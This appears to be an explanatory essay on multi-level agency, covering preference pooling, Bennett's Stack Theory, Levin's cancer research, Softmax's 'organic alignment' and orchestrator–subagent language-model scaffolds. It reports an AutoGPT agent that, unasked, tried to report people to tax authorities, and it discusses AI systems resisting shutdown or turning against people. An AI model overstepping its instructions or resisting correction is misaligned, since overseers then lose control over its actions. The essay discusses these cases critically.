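One objection is that this argument assumes a shortsighted use of the veto. The agreement gives the friends an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni. Vetoing keeps the same chance of anchovy but replaces pepperoni with mushroom, which both friends like less. They can therefore see that the agreement is better without deciding how anchovy compares with the other toppings. An agent that plans ahead like this might avoid waste and still have incomplete preferences. The question matters to AI researchers because the philosopher Elliott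 Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

Agreements can also fail because they take effort to make or because members have private information. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no voluntary bargaining procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens.

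### Coalitions with separate members

People can also manipulate Harsanyi's sum by exaggerating their preferences. If David claims that anchovy is worth 5 to him instead of 3, its total becomes 6 and it beats pepperoni. John can exaggerate too. A fixed sum also doesn't let the friends take turns. If they order every Friday, pepperoni wins every time, however long David has waited for anchovy.

Richard Ngo argues in *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025) that merging agents into one utility maximizer is too inflexible. He proposes a theory of *coalitional agency*, in which members keep their own goals and make decisions through procedures that give them reasons to be honest. He suggests building on prediction markets, auctions and voting.

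In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If a ticket costs 60 cents and a trader thinks the event is 70% likely, she expects to make 10 cents by buying one, so she has an incentive to reveal what she believes. An auction can similarly reveal how much people want something. If the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, nobody can do better than bidding what the item is worth to them. Voting lets members influence a decision even if they have nothing to spend.

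A mind could work partly like a market. Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, describes a model that Caspar Oesterheld helped develop, in which simple agents bid for control of the next action and the winner receives whatever reward follows. Every agent gets a regular allowance, so one that has been unlucky can eventually bid again. The allowance partly addresses Kulveit's worry that parts with less computing power would lose out in a pure market.

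Of the three procedures, voting encourages honesty the least. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if at least three options can win, every voting rule that doesn't involve chance either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her preferences. Majority voting can also leave a group with inconsistent views, as the discursive dilemma shows. Coalitional agency is more a research program than a finished theory, because it doesn't yet have equations that combine the three procedures.

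### When everyone gains from pooling

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) defines agents precisely enough to prove theorems about them. It represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, the agent favors outcomes to which it gives a high probability. Its welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of that probability, a choice that matches how developers train language models.

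A group can combine its members' distributions in two ways. A *linear pool* takes the average. A *logarithmic pool* multiplies the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose John and David now have the following distributions and equal weights:

| | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | John's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
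| John | 80% | 19% | 1% | −0.54 |
| David | 80% | 1% | 19% | |
| Logarithmic pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.51 |
| Linear pool | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.81 |

The last column shows John's average welfare if the outcome comes from the distribution in that row. He is better off with the logarithmic pool than on his own, and by symmetry so is David. Each gets the topping he doesn't want a little more often, but they also get pepperoni more often, because each nearly rules out the other's second choice. The linear pool, which is like choosing one of the friends at random and letting him decide, makes both worse off.

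Lee and colleagues define an agent's *welfare gap* as its expected welfare under the pool minus its expected welfare on its own. The gap equals

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ),

where Pᵢ is the agent's distribution, P is the pool, H measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL measures how far P is from Pᵢ and is never negative. Averaging distributions makes the result at least as spread out as the members are on average. In a linear pool, the weighted average of the gaps therefore can't be above zero, so it is impossible for some members to gain without others losing.

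With only two outcomes, a logarithmic pool can't make two agents both better off either. Suppose one agent gives pepperoni 90% and the other gives it 60%. With equal weights, the pool gives it about 79%. The first agent wanted more than that, so it is worse off. The pooled probability always lies between the two agents' probabilities, and one of the agents would gain only if it lay outside that range. With three or more outcomes, Lee and colleagues prove that everyone can gain, as the friends do, but also that some sets of agents are incompatible whatever weights they use.

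The theory also covers members who have parts. Replacing a member with subagents that pool to the same distribution leaves the group's distribution unchanged, but the subagents may not all gain when the member does. Suppose John has two equally weighted parts. One gives mushroom 70% and pepperoni almost 30%, while the other gives pepperoni about 97%. Their logarithmic pool is John's distribution. When he joins David, John gains, but the part that likes mushroom falls from −0.63 to −1.39, because the group gives mushroom only 5%. Lee and colleagues compare this to someone who benefits from joining a productive group although her desire for sleep does not.

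They also prove that any such distribution is the logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents. Being able to divide a system into subagents is therefore not evidence that it contains any. Lee and colleagues accept that the parts in their theory needn't correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model.

### How far the theories meet the requirements

| Theory | Same type at every level | Objects are agents | Describes real situations |
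|---|---|---|---|
| Voting that yields a contract | No | Only the voters | Members' influence on the group only |
| Nested active inference | Yes | Yes, if blankets and beliefs are enough | In principle, but with few worked cases |
| Two-scale simulation | Not yet, since the system has no senses or actions | Only the individuals | Only a simple search task |
| Harsanyi's sum | Yes | Yes | No distrust, turn-taking or influence on members |
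| Committee with vetoes | Only if its members can be committees | Yes | Deadlocks and bargains |
| Coalitional agency | That is the aim | Yes | Potentially many, but the theory is unfinished |
| Logarithmic pooling | Yes | Doubtful | Conflicts between levels, but not how a group changes its members |

John has complete preferences and the committee doesn't, so they seem to be different types of object. Defining an agent as a committee of one or more members avoids this problem. John is then a committee with one member, and a committee of committees is also a committee.

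Logarithmic pooling has a neater structure, but it defines an agent too loosely, by a probability distribution. A loaded die also has one, yet it has no goals and takes no actions. The theory lets members' weights change but doesn't describe how a group changes its members' own distributions, so it needs further assumptions to express a cult's effect on its members. Nested active inference has beliefs, goals and actions at every level, and probably comes closest to what Kulveit wants. Its main weakness is that it lacks detailed cases in which both levels act and researchers set neither level's goals.

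A scale-free theory may also be the wrong goal. A reader of Ngo's essay objected that it would leave out much of what we want to predict. How far ahead an agent plans may depend on how quickly competition removes agents of its kind, so a company can invest for ten years only if no rival could bankrupt it sooner. Ants in a colony cooperate largely because natural selection acts on the colony as a unit. Even these factors don't explain how millions of people who aren't close relatives can build a country.

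Kaufmann and colleagues also note that cells have little choice about taking part in a body, but people can neglect a group's goals to pursue their own, and the boundaries of their groups shift and overlap. For example, an employee can also belong to a union and a church, and she can resign. A theory with one fixed Markov blanket for each level would not capture these shifts and overlaps.

A defender could reply that a theory can have the same form at every scale and still give different results. Newton's laws apply to both a tennis ball and a planet, but air resistance matters only for the ball. A theory of nested agents might similarly include variables for how easily members can leave and how quickly failing groups disappear. Researchers would then have to measure these separately for cells, ants and firms, and much of what we want to know about each would come from those measurements.

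## How multi-level systems differ from single-level agents

The parts of a multi-level system can act for themselves, so the system can adapt in more places than a single-level agent can, but it can also fail in ways that a single-level agent can't. Animal cells, for example, descend from organisms that lived alone, and a cell that stops cooperating with its neighbors can go on feeding, growing and dividing. A chip that comes loose in a GPU cluster stops working, since it has no goals of its own.

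### Abstraction, distribution and delegation

In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues that living things adapt more efficiently than today's AI because they adapt at more levels. He measures intelligence by how few examples and how little energy a system needs to adapt. A program that plays a game brilliantly after a million rounds of practice could therefore be less intelligent than an animal that plays it passably after fifty.

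His Stack Theory describes a system as a stack of layers and distinguishes three easily confused properties. *Abstraction* is how the layers relate to one another. A predictive model may depend on a machine-learning library, the library on CUDA (a platform for programming GPUs), and CUDA on the GPU. *Distribution* is how work spreads within a layer; for example, the same model can run on one GPU or fifty. *Delegation* is how far down the stack adaptive control reaches.

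A cluster of fifty GPUs distributes work widely but delegates none of it, because no GPU has independent control over what it does. A GPU removed from the cluster doesn't continue the cluster's job or start a different one. Bennett also compares food stamps with a basic income. Both might give the same people the same resources, but food stamps delegate less because they limit what people can buy.

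Layers of abstraction mostly coincide with levels of composition in a body, because the lower layers are smaller parts, but the two often differ in a computer.

Bennett gives several reasons to expect delegation to help. A drone swarm that depends on one leader fails if the leader crashes, while a swarm whose drones each negotiate with their neighbors can keep working after losing any one of them. In armies that practice "mission command", senior officers state the purpose of an operation and let the units closest to events decide how to achieve it. Nordbat 2, a Nordic peacekeeping force in Bosnia in the early 1990s, worked this way, and Bennett cites research that found it much more effective than a Dutch force in the same region that followed rules more strictly. Programs in C, which is closer to the hardware than Python, can also run much more efficiently than Python programs.

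He offers these as illustrations, not proof. Two peacekeeping forces differ in many ways besides their rules. The programming example shows only that an engineer can gain by working at a lower layer, even if that layer doesn't adapt by itself.

### The Law of the Stack

Bennett's formal argument starts with a set of possible states of the world. In his terminology, a *program* is a set of those states, such as all the states in which a robot's arm is up. A layer's *vocabulary* is the finite list of programs available to it. A *statement* is any selection from the vocabulary whose programs can all be true together, and a *policy* is a statement that constrains what the system does.

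A *completion* of a policy is the policy itself or any statement that adds more programs to it. Bennett writes the set of completions of a policy π as Ext(π) and calls their number, |Ext(π)|, the policy's *weakness*. A weaker policy constrains the system less, so in this theory weakness is usually an advantage.

Suppose a robot's vocabulary contains only "arm up" and "hand closed", and both can be true at once. The policy that requires nothing has four completions:

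- requiring nothing more;
- arm up;
- hand closed;
- arm up and hand closed.

The policy "arm up" has only two completions, one that also requires a closed hand and one that doesn't. If the robot can't close its hand while its arm is up, the policy that requires nothing has three completions instead of four.

The lower layer's policy determines the vocabulary of the layer above. Each of that policy's completions is true in a certain set of states, and that set becomes a program in the upper vocabulary. The upper layer also has a task, with some inputs and a set O of correct outputs. A policy is correct if it allows exactly those outputs for those inputs. A correct policy may also have completions outside the task, which give the system some room to deal with new situations. The *utility* of the task, ε, is the largest number of these extra completions that any correct policy has.

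If the upper layer has at least one correct policy, the Law of the Stack holds:

ε + |O| ≤ 2^|Ext(π)|,

where π is the policy of the layer below. The proof only requires counting:

1. By the definition of utility, the best correct policy in the upper layer has exactly ε + |O| completions.
2. Each completion is a selection from the upper vocabulary, and a vocabulary of n programs allows at most 2ⁿ selections.
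3. Each program in the upper vocabulary comes from a completion of π, so n is at most |Ext(π)|.

A lower-level policy with three completions therefore allows a total of at most 2³ = 8 at the level above, and one with four allows at most 2⁴ = 16. If an upper-level task has four correct outputs and a utility of 2, the total is 4 + 2 = 6, so the lower-level policy needs at least three completions, because two would allow a total of only 2² = 4.

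### Whether the law favors biology

Bennett concludes that a system can't adapt well at high layers unless its lower layers adapt too. The law is correct, but it doesn't establish this conclusion.

One reason is that the limit is very loose. A policy with 100 completions gives the layer above a limit of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The total reaches the limit only if all the upper programs can be true together and the task excludes nothing, so that every completion of an input counts as correct. The robot that can't close its hand with its arm up has three completions, but the layer above has six statements instead of eight, because two of the eight selections combine "arm up" with "hand closed".

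Many statements also mean the same thing. When the robot can raise its arm and close its hand at once, the upper layer has 16 statements, but they describe only four conditions. For example, selecting "arm up" and "hand closed" separately has the same effect as selecting the single program for both. Bennett proves that every statement in an upper layer is true in the same states as some statement in the layer below. The exponential growth therefore comes from counting different ways to express the same conditions, so the upper layer doesn't gain exponentially many new things to do.

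Bennett says that raising utility at the upper level requires a weaker policy at the lower level. This follows only if the total is already at its limit. If the total is 6 and the limit is 16, a different lower policy that also has four completions might suit the upper task better and raise the total to 7. He derives a similar limit on how far an upper layer can reduce its free energy, but it rules nothing out, because free energy in his model can't be negative and the minimum he derives is never above zero.

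Leaving options open is also different from adapting. The lower policy in the law is a fixed constraint, and the inequality doesn't represent time or change. A processor's instruction set stays the same for the life of the chip, but it leaves many options open, since a set of 50 instructions allows about 10¹⁷ sequences of ten. A layer can therefore be fixed and still be weak in Bennett's sense. A layer that adapts constantly may also leave few options open, like an organ that keeps adjusting to hold the blood's salt level steady.

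Bennett's best reply compares a layer to a window. A fixed window may have a wide view, but nobody can turn it toward something it doesn't face. A muscle that grows with use lets an animal make movements it couldn't make before, whereas better software can't make a robot's motor stronger. This is a real advantage of adaptable parts, but it concerns which options a system has, and the law concerns only how many.

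He could also appeal to efficiency. Software on an ordinary processor can imitate changes in the hardware, but doing so takes time and energy. This argument fits his definition of intelligence well, although the law has no term for energy or for the number of examples a system needs. To connect weakness with learning, he cites experiments in which a program that preferred weak policies outperformed one that preferred simple policies by 110% to 500%. These experiments compare learning rules and don't show that hardware should adapt.

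The case for biology therefore depends on experiments. Bennett mentions one in which human brain cells connected to a computer learned to play Pong from fewer examples than a reinforcement-learning program needed. But brain cells differ from the program in many ways, so delegation may not be the reason. He suggests a better test, in which researchers would give several systems the same overall goal and vary only whether their lower layers, such as firmware or body shape, can adapt. If the systems with adaptable lower layers learned faster or used less energy, that would be much stronger evidence than the theorem. His claim is about current AI systems, most of which adapt mainly in software, and not about every possible AI system.

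### Cancer as a loss of the larger goal

Parts that can adapt on their own can also stop serving the whole. In *Bioelectrical approaches to cancer* (2021), Levin describes cancer as a breakdown of the communication that lets cells work together toward large-scale goals, such as building an organ. The cells then return to the simpler goals of single-celled life and treat the rest of the body as part of their surroundings. On this view, a cancer cell may be as competent as its neighbors, but its cognitive light cone, the scale of the goals it can pursue, has shrunk.

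*The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* draws three predictions from this idea. Doctors should be able to detect cancer early by monitoring communication between cells, disrupting that communication should cause cancer in cells with normal genes, and restoring it should suppress cancer in cells with faulty genes. Levin's laboratory has tested these predictions in frogs.

When researchers weakened the voltage across the membranes of certain cells in tadpoles, pigment cells a considerable distance away multiplied too much, grew branches and invaded blood vessels and soft tissue, as melanoma cells do (Chernet and Levin, 2014, *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*). Nobody had damaged the pigment cells' DNA or exposed them to a carcinogen. Serotonin carried the signal. According to *Resting potential, oncogene-induced tumorigenesis,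 and metastasis*, changing the voltage of very few cells was enough, and the effect was all or nothing.

Chernet and Levin tested whether distant cells could suppress tumors. They injected RNA from a cancer-causing gene into one cell of a 16-cell frog embryo, which produces tumor-like growths in up to half of embryos. Like human tumors, the growths had many dividing cells and were acidic and short of oxygen. In some embryos, the researchers also injected a distant cell with RNA for a channel that strengthens the voltage of that cell's descendants. With one cancer gene, 29% fewer embryos developed growths. With another, the reduction was 35% in the paper's text but 39% in a figure caption. The cancer-causing protein was still present in embryos that had no visible growth.

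*Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis* reports that researchers could also remove existing growths by using light to control the cells' voltage.

These results are good evidence that a cancer gene's effect depends on the rest of the body. They less clearly show that cells lose and regain a shared goal. Chernet and Levin think the distant cells act through butyrate, a chemical that bacteria in the tadpole produce. *Xenopus Models of Cancer* summarizes the idea as tumor cells taking up more butyrate and therefore dividing less. A drug that slowed cell division would have the same effect without carrying any information about the body's plan. Levin could answer that every signal needs a physical carrier, but we would then want evidence that butyrate carries information about what the tissue should build.

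### Tumors that stay connected

A later experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that cancer cells have lost contact with the body. Chernet, Fields and Levin injected embryos with a cancer gene and two dyes (*Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, 2015). One dye was small enough to pass through gap junctions, the channels between neighboring cells, and the other was too large. In all five embryos they tested, the small dye had spread from the tumor into healthy tissue, so the tumor cells were still connected to their neighbors.

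The researchers then blocked gap junctions in different parts of the embryo. The share of embryos with tumors fell by 6.6% when they blocked the junctions in the tumor cells, and by 15.8% when they blocked them only in distant tissue, whereas it should have risen if isolation causes cancer. Adding gap junctions outside the tumor cells raised the share by 6.4% to 11.4%. The team concluded that gap junctions can carry signals that promote tumors as well as signals that suppress them.

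Other research also suggests that the amount of communication isn't what matters most. *Sub-millivolt voltage imaging reveals gap junction-mediated bioelectric contact inhibition* notes that cells often lose their gap junctions early in tumor development, but that the proteins that form these channels often reappear later, when the cancer is spreading. The review *Cancer* describes waves of electrical activity that pass through groups of breast cancer cells but not through healthy breast tissue. A tumor may therefore be more like a faction whose members still cooperate than a crowd of cells acting independently.

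Weak voltage doesn't always lead to cancer, either. *The Bioelectric Code* points out that when researchers weakened the voltage in parts of cut flatworms, the worms grew extra heads rather than tumors. The effect of a voltage evidently depends on where it is and on what the surrounding cells are doing.

### Rival accounts of cancer

The usual explanation of cancer starts with mutations. A mutation makes a cell divide more than it should, its descendants multiply, and further mutations give some of them more advantages. This explains why some cancers run in families and why drugs aimed at particular mutated genes can work. It less easily explains why some carcinogens don't alter DNA and why researchers find no mutations in some tumors.

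The biologists Carlos Sonnenschein and Ana Soto proposed in 1999 that cancer begins in the tissue rather than in a single cell. In their tissue organization field theory, carcinogens disrupt the interactions that normally keep cells in order. Paul Davies and Charles Lineweaver suggested in 2011 that cancer cells revert to how cells lived at the time of the earliest animals, together in loose groups. If a tumor's cells still communicate, this idea fits the tumor better than the idea that its cells have returned to solitary life.

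Cancer is a conflict between levels even on the mutation account, because cells that divide quickly outcompete their neighbors at the body's expense. Levin's more distinctive claims are that a failure of communication can come first, and that correcting it can help even if the mutations remain. The frog experiments support both claims to some extent, but they were done in his own laboratory on embryos and young tadpoles, and the suppression was only partial. If 50 of every 100 injected embryos would have developed growths, a 35% reduction would still leave about 33 with growths.

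### When no policy suits every part

Bennett describes a different way for a collective to break up. He gives each part of the system a set of acceptable policies, and the collective can act as one only if some policy is in every set. Pressure from above or from the environment makes the sets smaller. If the sets no longer share a policy, the system is *over-constrained*.

For example, suppose three musicians want to rehearse together in a hall:

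| Musician | Free evenings |
|---|---|
| Ana | Monday, Tuesday, Thursday |
| Ben | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday |
| Cleo | Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday |

Ana, Ben and Cleo can all meet on Tuesday. If the hall starts closing on Tuesdays, the trio can't rehearse, but Ana and Ben can still meet on Monday, Ben and Cleo on Wednesday, and Ana and Cleo on Thursday. Bennett calls a subset that can still act together a *splinter*, which can be as small as one musician practicing alone. He proves that an over-constrained system can act only through splinters, because a policy that suited every part would be in every part's set, and no such policy exists.

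He compares this to cancer but calls it "a formal analogue rather than a biological claim". The comparison leaves out much of what makes cancer dangerous. Ana and Ben's duo doesn't grow, take Cleo's instruments or spread to other halls. Bennett and Levin also suggest different causes. Levin's account is that cells become disconnected from the collective, so the remedy is to reconnect them, whereas Bennett's is that the collective demands too much of its parts and should demand less.

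Bennett therefore advises designers to constrain parts no more than the job requires. In his model, removing a constraint never eliminates a policy that the parts share. But a shared policy is useful only if the parts settle on it. Suppose the three musicians are free all five weekday evenings, can't talk to each other, and each pick one at random. The chance that they all pick the same evening is 5 × (1/5)³, or 4%. If the hall opens only on Tuesdays, they will all come on Tuesday. So constraints can help parts coordinate, especially when communication is poor.

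Parts can also coordinate without anyone limiting their choices. In *An ability to respond begins with inner alignment*, Tissot, Levin and colleagues simulated very simple agents that each choose between two actions to reduce their own stress. When positive feedback affected the timing of their responses, the agents synchronized. The groups they formed then quite suddenly began to respond to outside stresses in the same minimal way as the original agents. The researchers built the individual agents' abilities into the model, but not the groups'. This is a small example of a higher level forming without a controller, though it doesn't show whether the result is good for the agents.

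### Organic and hierarchical alignment

Softmax, a San Francisco start-up founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, wants to use this kind of coordination to make AI safe. Its *Align to flourish* defines alignment as agreement on fundamental goals and contrasts two kinds. In *hierarchical alignment*, someone gives an AI system rules or orders and makes it follow them. In *organic alignment*, agents that depend on one another learn different roles and come to share the goal of helping the whole group flourish. Softmax's main example is the body, in which liver cells and muscle cells do different work but both support the organism.

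Softmax argues that hierarchical alignment works only until the rules or the person in charge are wrong, and that this becomes more likely as the subordinate becomes smarter. It expects an organically aligned agent to get better at cooperating as it gets smarter. The company plans to train small groups of agents in simple game-like worlds. Successful groups would become the members of larger groups, and after many rounds the agents would be capable enough to join groups with people. This plan is not evidence that the method works.

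Shear has said that organic alignment fails like cancer and hierarchical alignment fails like coups. In cancer, some parts stop working for the whole. In a coup, someone seizes the top position and the rest of the organization carries out new orders. Shear usefully admits that organic alignment has its own way of failing, but real systems can fail in both ways. For example, a faction in an army may first stop following orders and then take over the government.

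Some critics object that Softmax is working on a different problem from alignment as AI researchers often define it, which is getting a system to try to do what its operator wants. They doubt that training agents to cooperate in simulated worlds would make them follow a specification. Softmax accepts that it wouldn't. It argues that any fixed specification of good behavior will fail in situations its writers didn't foresee, and that an AI system that simply obeyed people would eventually carry out a bad order. In its view, only a system that cares about people and sees itself as part of the same civilization could be safe. Even if that is true, it gives no reason to think that the training would produce such a system. The ability to correct or stop the system therefore remains valuable until someone can check whether the training has worked.

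Another objection is that human groups, which Softmax uses as examples of organic alignment, have also produced Stalin and Mao. A person can rise by appearing to share a group's goals and then use the group for his own ends. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026) argues that the parts of a decentralized system align with an abstract "governor" that exists in the relationships among them, such as prices in an economy. If so, even agents without a boss may be aligned with something bad. For example, buyers and sellers can coordinate well through prices while poisoning a river that neither owns.

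AI systems might also come to regard people as parasites on the group. The comparison with bodies makes this worry worse, because a healthy body attacks what it doesn't recognize as part of itself. Bodies also have advantages that a group of people and AI systems would lack. Nearly all of an animal's cells descend from one egg and carry almost the same genes, so they usually gain no evolutionary advantage by competing. A cell that goes wrong may destroy itself, or the immune system may kill it. Cooperation in the body therefore depends partly on kinship and force. Softmax emphasizes mutual dependence, which would weaken if AI systems stopped needing people.

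Softmax's goal also differs from multi-level cognition as Levin describes it. In Levin's account, a cell can help build a limb without any information about the limb. Softmax wants each agent to hold the goal of the group's flourishing. Such a group is more like the rowers who all want to win, and it has multi-level cognition only if it has another goal that no member holds.

### What single-level agents do better

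A single-level agent has no internal disagreements to settle, so it spends no time on negotiation. It can't deadlock like a honeybee swarm with two equally good sites, or turn down a useful exchange because one member vetoes it. This advantage matters most when everyone has to change at once. Sweden isn't a single-level agent, but it had to act like one when it switched to driving on the right in 1967. Every driver had to switch on the same morning, because letting each town pick its own date would have caused crashes.

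Central decisions work less well when conditions differ from place to place and the people in charge can't learn about them in time. A national government can set the date for a change in traffic rules, but it can't easily know which bakery needs more flour today. Friedrich Hayek made this argument against central planning, and Bennett uses it to argue for delegation.

Fixed parts also make a system easier to test. If every chip of a given model carries out instructions the same way, an engineer who tests a program on one chip can reasonably expect the same result on the others. Chips that adapted to their own experience could behave differently from each other after a year, and the engineer would have to test them separately. The rigidity that Bennett criticizes in computers is therefore part of what makes them reliable.

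Accountability is also clearer for single-level agents. If one does something harmful, investigators can examine what it wanted, what it believed and how it chose, and then correct whichever was at fault. Fault is harder to locate in the museum that buys a building although all three of its trustees oppose the purchase. Each trustee voted honestly, and the decision came from the way the museum combined their votes. Investigators would have to examine that procedure as well as the trustees' reasons, and changing one trustee's mind might not prevent the next mistake.

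A single agent's advantage in accountability is smaller in practice than in theory. A system with one boundary and one decision procedure can still be too complicated for anyone to work out why it acted. An organization can make itself more accountable by keeping minutes and making a named person responsible for each decision. A court does something similar when its judges publish their votes and reasons.

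## Scaffolded language models compared with nested agents

Many AI systems now consist of several runs of a language model that share a task. One run assigns work to the others, reads their results and requests changes, much as a manager does in a company. Companies usually have multi-level cognition. But these systems also run the same software many times, like the GPU cluster, which doesn't have multi-level cognition.

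### How a scaffold works

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text and repeating.

By itself, a language model can only produce text. To look something up or run other software, it needs a *scaffold*, an ordinary program that builds its prompts, runs its tools, stores its memory and chains its calls. Scaffolds can be very simple. The essay *Scaffolded LLMs: Less Obvious Concerns* (2023) treats even code that just adds "Let's think step by step" to every question as a scaffold.

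Myung Ho Kim (2025), in *Structured Cognition for Behavioral Intelligence in Large Language Model Agents*, uses a small travel decision to compare scaffolds. The instruction is to choose San Francisco if it is warmer than 77°F, otherwise Miami if it is warmer than 82°F, and otherwise New York. A scaffold can handle this in a loop:

1. It builds a prompt from the instruction, a list of the available tools and anything useful in memory.
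2. It sends the prompt to the model, which writes a request for the weather in San Francisco.
3. It parses the request, which means that it picks out the name of the tool and the name of the city.
4. It runs the weather tool, which returns 74°F.
5. It stores the result in memory.
6. It builds a new prompt that includes the result and calls the model again.

In the next round, the model calls the tool for Miami, and the tool returns 84°F. The model then chooses Miami, and the scaffold stops the loop.

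In a common design called ReAct, the growing prompt is also the memory. Kim notes that even on such a short task, the model may look up Miami twice, or choose New York because it no longer takes the 84°F into account. His own design keeps the memory in a separate store and has a controller check each proposed action before the scaffold carries it out. In 360 test runs on three kinds of task, this design succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 70% to 77% for the other designs with the same model and tools. Kim calls the study preliminary, and the tasks were simple, but it suggests that the scaffold itself affects the success rate.

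Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three equations:

- aₜ = π(hₜ)
- oₜ = E(aₜ)
- hₜ₊₁ = hₜ followed by (aₜ, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the history at step t, π is the decision function that the model provides, aₜ is the action, E is the environment and oₜ is what the environment returns. The history starts with h₀, which contains the task. There is no separate term for the agent's goal, so the goal is only text at the start of the history. When the history gets too long for the model, the scaffold has to cut part of it but should keep the task.

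### The model as a processor

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2023), in *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers*, compared scaffolded language models to an ordinary computer. The model is the processor. The prompt is the working memory, which is fast but small, and a database of saved text is the disk. The scaffold is the program that determines what the processor works on next. A basic operation in this kind of computer takes one piece of text and returns another, such as a summary, whereas one in an ordinary computer might add two numbers.

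*Scaffolded LLMs* points out that a language model can act as a NOR gate, a component that outputs "true" only if both its inputs are false. Engineers can build any digital circuit out of NOR gates, so in principle they could build one out of language models, though it would be extremely slow. The models' abilities would hardly matter, because a few transistors could replace each model. The whole circuit might do something clever, but its parts would be mechanisms, like the people in Block's imaginary brain who follow rules about when to signal.

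People usually give language models instructions that leave a lot open, and the model fills in the rest. *Scaffolded LLMs* mentions Dan Neidle's claim that an early system called AutoGPT, which he had asked to find people advertising tax-avoidance schemes, found some and then also tried to report them to the British tax authority. A processor instructed to add two numbers does only that, so Millidge's comparison of a language model to a processor describes how text moves through the system better than it describes what the model does with the text.

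### Orchestrators and subagents

In many systems of 2025 and 2026, one model run, the *orchestrator*, divides a task among *subagents*, which are separate runs with their own prompts and histories. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes such a system. The orchestrator, called the lead agent, plans how to answer a question and saves the plan in case its history gets too long to keep. It then starts several subagents, which search for different things at the same time and send back what they find. The lead agent then decides whether to start more subagents or write the answer.

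This arrangement lets the system read far more than would fit into one history. It can also save money if the subagents use a cheaper model. Anthropic used its larger Opus model for the lead agent and its smaller Sonnet model for the subagents. *Scaffolded LLMs* describes an earlier system, SwiftSage, that similarly used a small model for simple decisions and a large one for difficult ones.

For an example, suppose that an online shop charges some customers twice. The payment service sometimes takes more than 30 seconds to answer, and the shop's program then assumes that the payment failed and sends it again. The owner doesn't know this. She asks a scaffolded system to find the fault and repair it without changing the customer database, which another team is working on. The orchestrator writes a plan to a file and starts three subagents:

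- An investigator looks through the shop's records for what the double charges have in common.
- A tester writes a test that reproduces a double charge.
- A programmer changes the payment code once the other two have reported.

The investigator finds that every double charge followed a long delay. The tester sets up a fake payment service that takes 40 seconds to answer, and the shop's program charges twice. The programmer then gives each payment its own number, so the payment service can recognize a repeat and ignore it. The test passes, and the orchestrator reports to the owner.

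The goal of ending the double charges is written in the orchestrator's prompt and the plan file. Anyone who can edit these can change the whole system's goal. Each subagent's goal is written in its own prompt.

The subagents share whatever the model learned in training, but each is given only its own part of the present case. The programmer has only a short summary of the shop's records. If the orchestrator didn't pass on the owner's condition, the programmer might store the payment numbers in the customer database and disrupt the other team's work. Kim and colleagues call this kind of loss a "coordination tax". It arises because a team has to compress into messages what a single agent would have in one history.

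After the repair, the new code, the test and perhaps the plan file remain. The scaffold usually discards the subagents' histories. The model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its predictions, have not changed. If another shop reports the same fault the next day, the system has to work it out again unless it has kept notes.

If the tester stops responding, the scaffold can detect this and the orchestrator can start another run with the same prompt. A wrong report does more damage. If the investigator wrongly concludes that impatient customers are clicking the button twice, the programmer disables the button after the first click. The tester's test still fails, so the orchestrator can send the investigator back to the records. Without that test, the orchestrator might have accepted the repair. If the orchestrator fails, the subagents may finish their tasks, but nothing combines their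 results unless the scaffold can restart the orchestrator from the plan file.

### The same trace through an ant colony

When a colony of rock ants moves to a better nest, its choice depends on many ants' rules for accepting a cavity and recruiting others, and on where those ants happen to be. The colony has nothing like a plan file, and nobody could redirect it by changing one ant's instructions, though an ant that has seen every cavity can sometimes make the choice.

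Most ants know only one cavity, so they are even less informed than the programmer. But they depend less on reports. A scout leads a nestmate to a cavity instead of describing it, and the nestmate inspects the cavity and may reject it. Other ants therefore don't automatically repeat a scout's mistake, whereas the programmer has to trust the investigator's summary.

The ants also live on after the task ends. Langridge, Franks and Sendova-Franks (2004), in *Improvement in collective performance with experience in ants*, found that colonies got faster over repeated moves, provided that the gaps between moves were short. The experience must have stayed in the ants or their surroundings, since nothing else kept a record of it.

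If a scout gets lost, the others that know the same cavity keep recruiting. No ant has to notice the loss or appoint a replacement. The queen does not direct the move either, since workers carry her to the new nest. The colony can still fail if it loses every scout that knew the better cavity, but no single part's failure would stop it the way losing the orchestrator stops the repair.

### Why the repair team falls short

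The repair system meets three of the four conditions for multi-level cognition fairly easily. Its parts are the orchestrator, the subagents and the scaffold. The orchestrator directs the subagents, but it is still one of the parts. A subagent seems to have cognition in the minimal sense, because a programmer subagent can undo a change that breaks something and try another. The whole system can also change its methods when they fail. The system and its subagents influence each other, since the system's organization determines which tools a subagent may use and the subagents' findings change the plan.

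The system fails the condition that the whole must have a goal no part holds, because the orchestrator holds the goal of ending the double charges and would pursue it by other means if these subagents failed. The top manager in feudal reinforcement learning likewise holds the goal of its whole system.

Critics can also argue that a scaffolded system is a single-level agent because its subagents' goals are only text that the orchestrator hands down. If the owner cancels the repair, the scaffold stops the investigator's run, and no investigator is left who still wants to finish, as there might be in a company. This is a real difference, but minimal cognition doesn't depend on where a goal came from, since ants have it without having chosen their goals.

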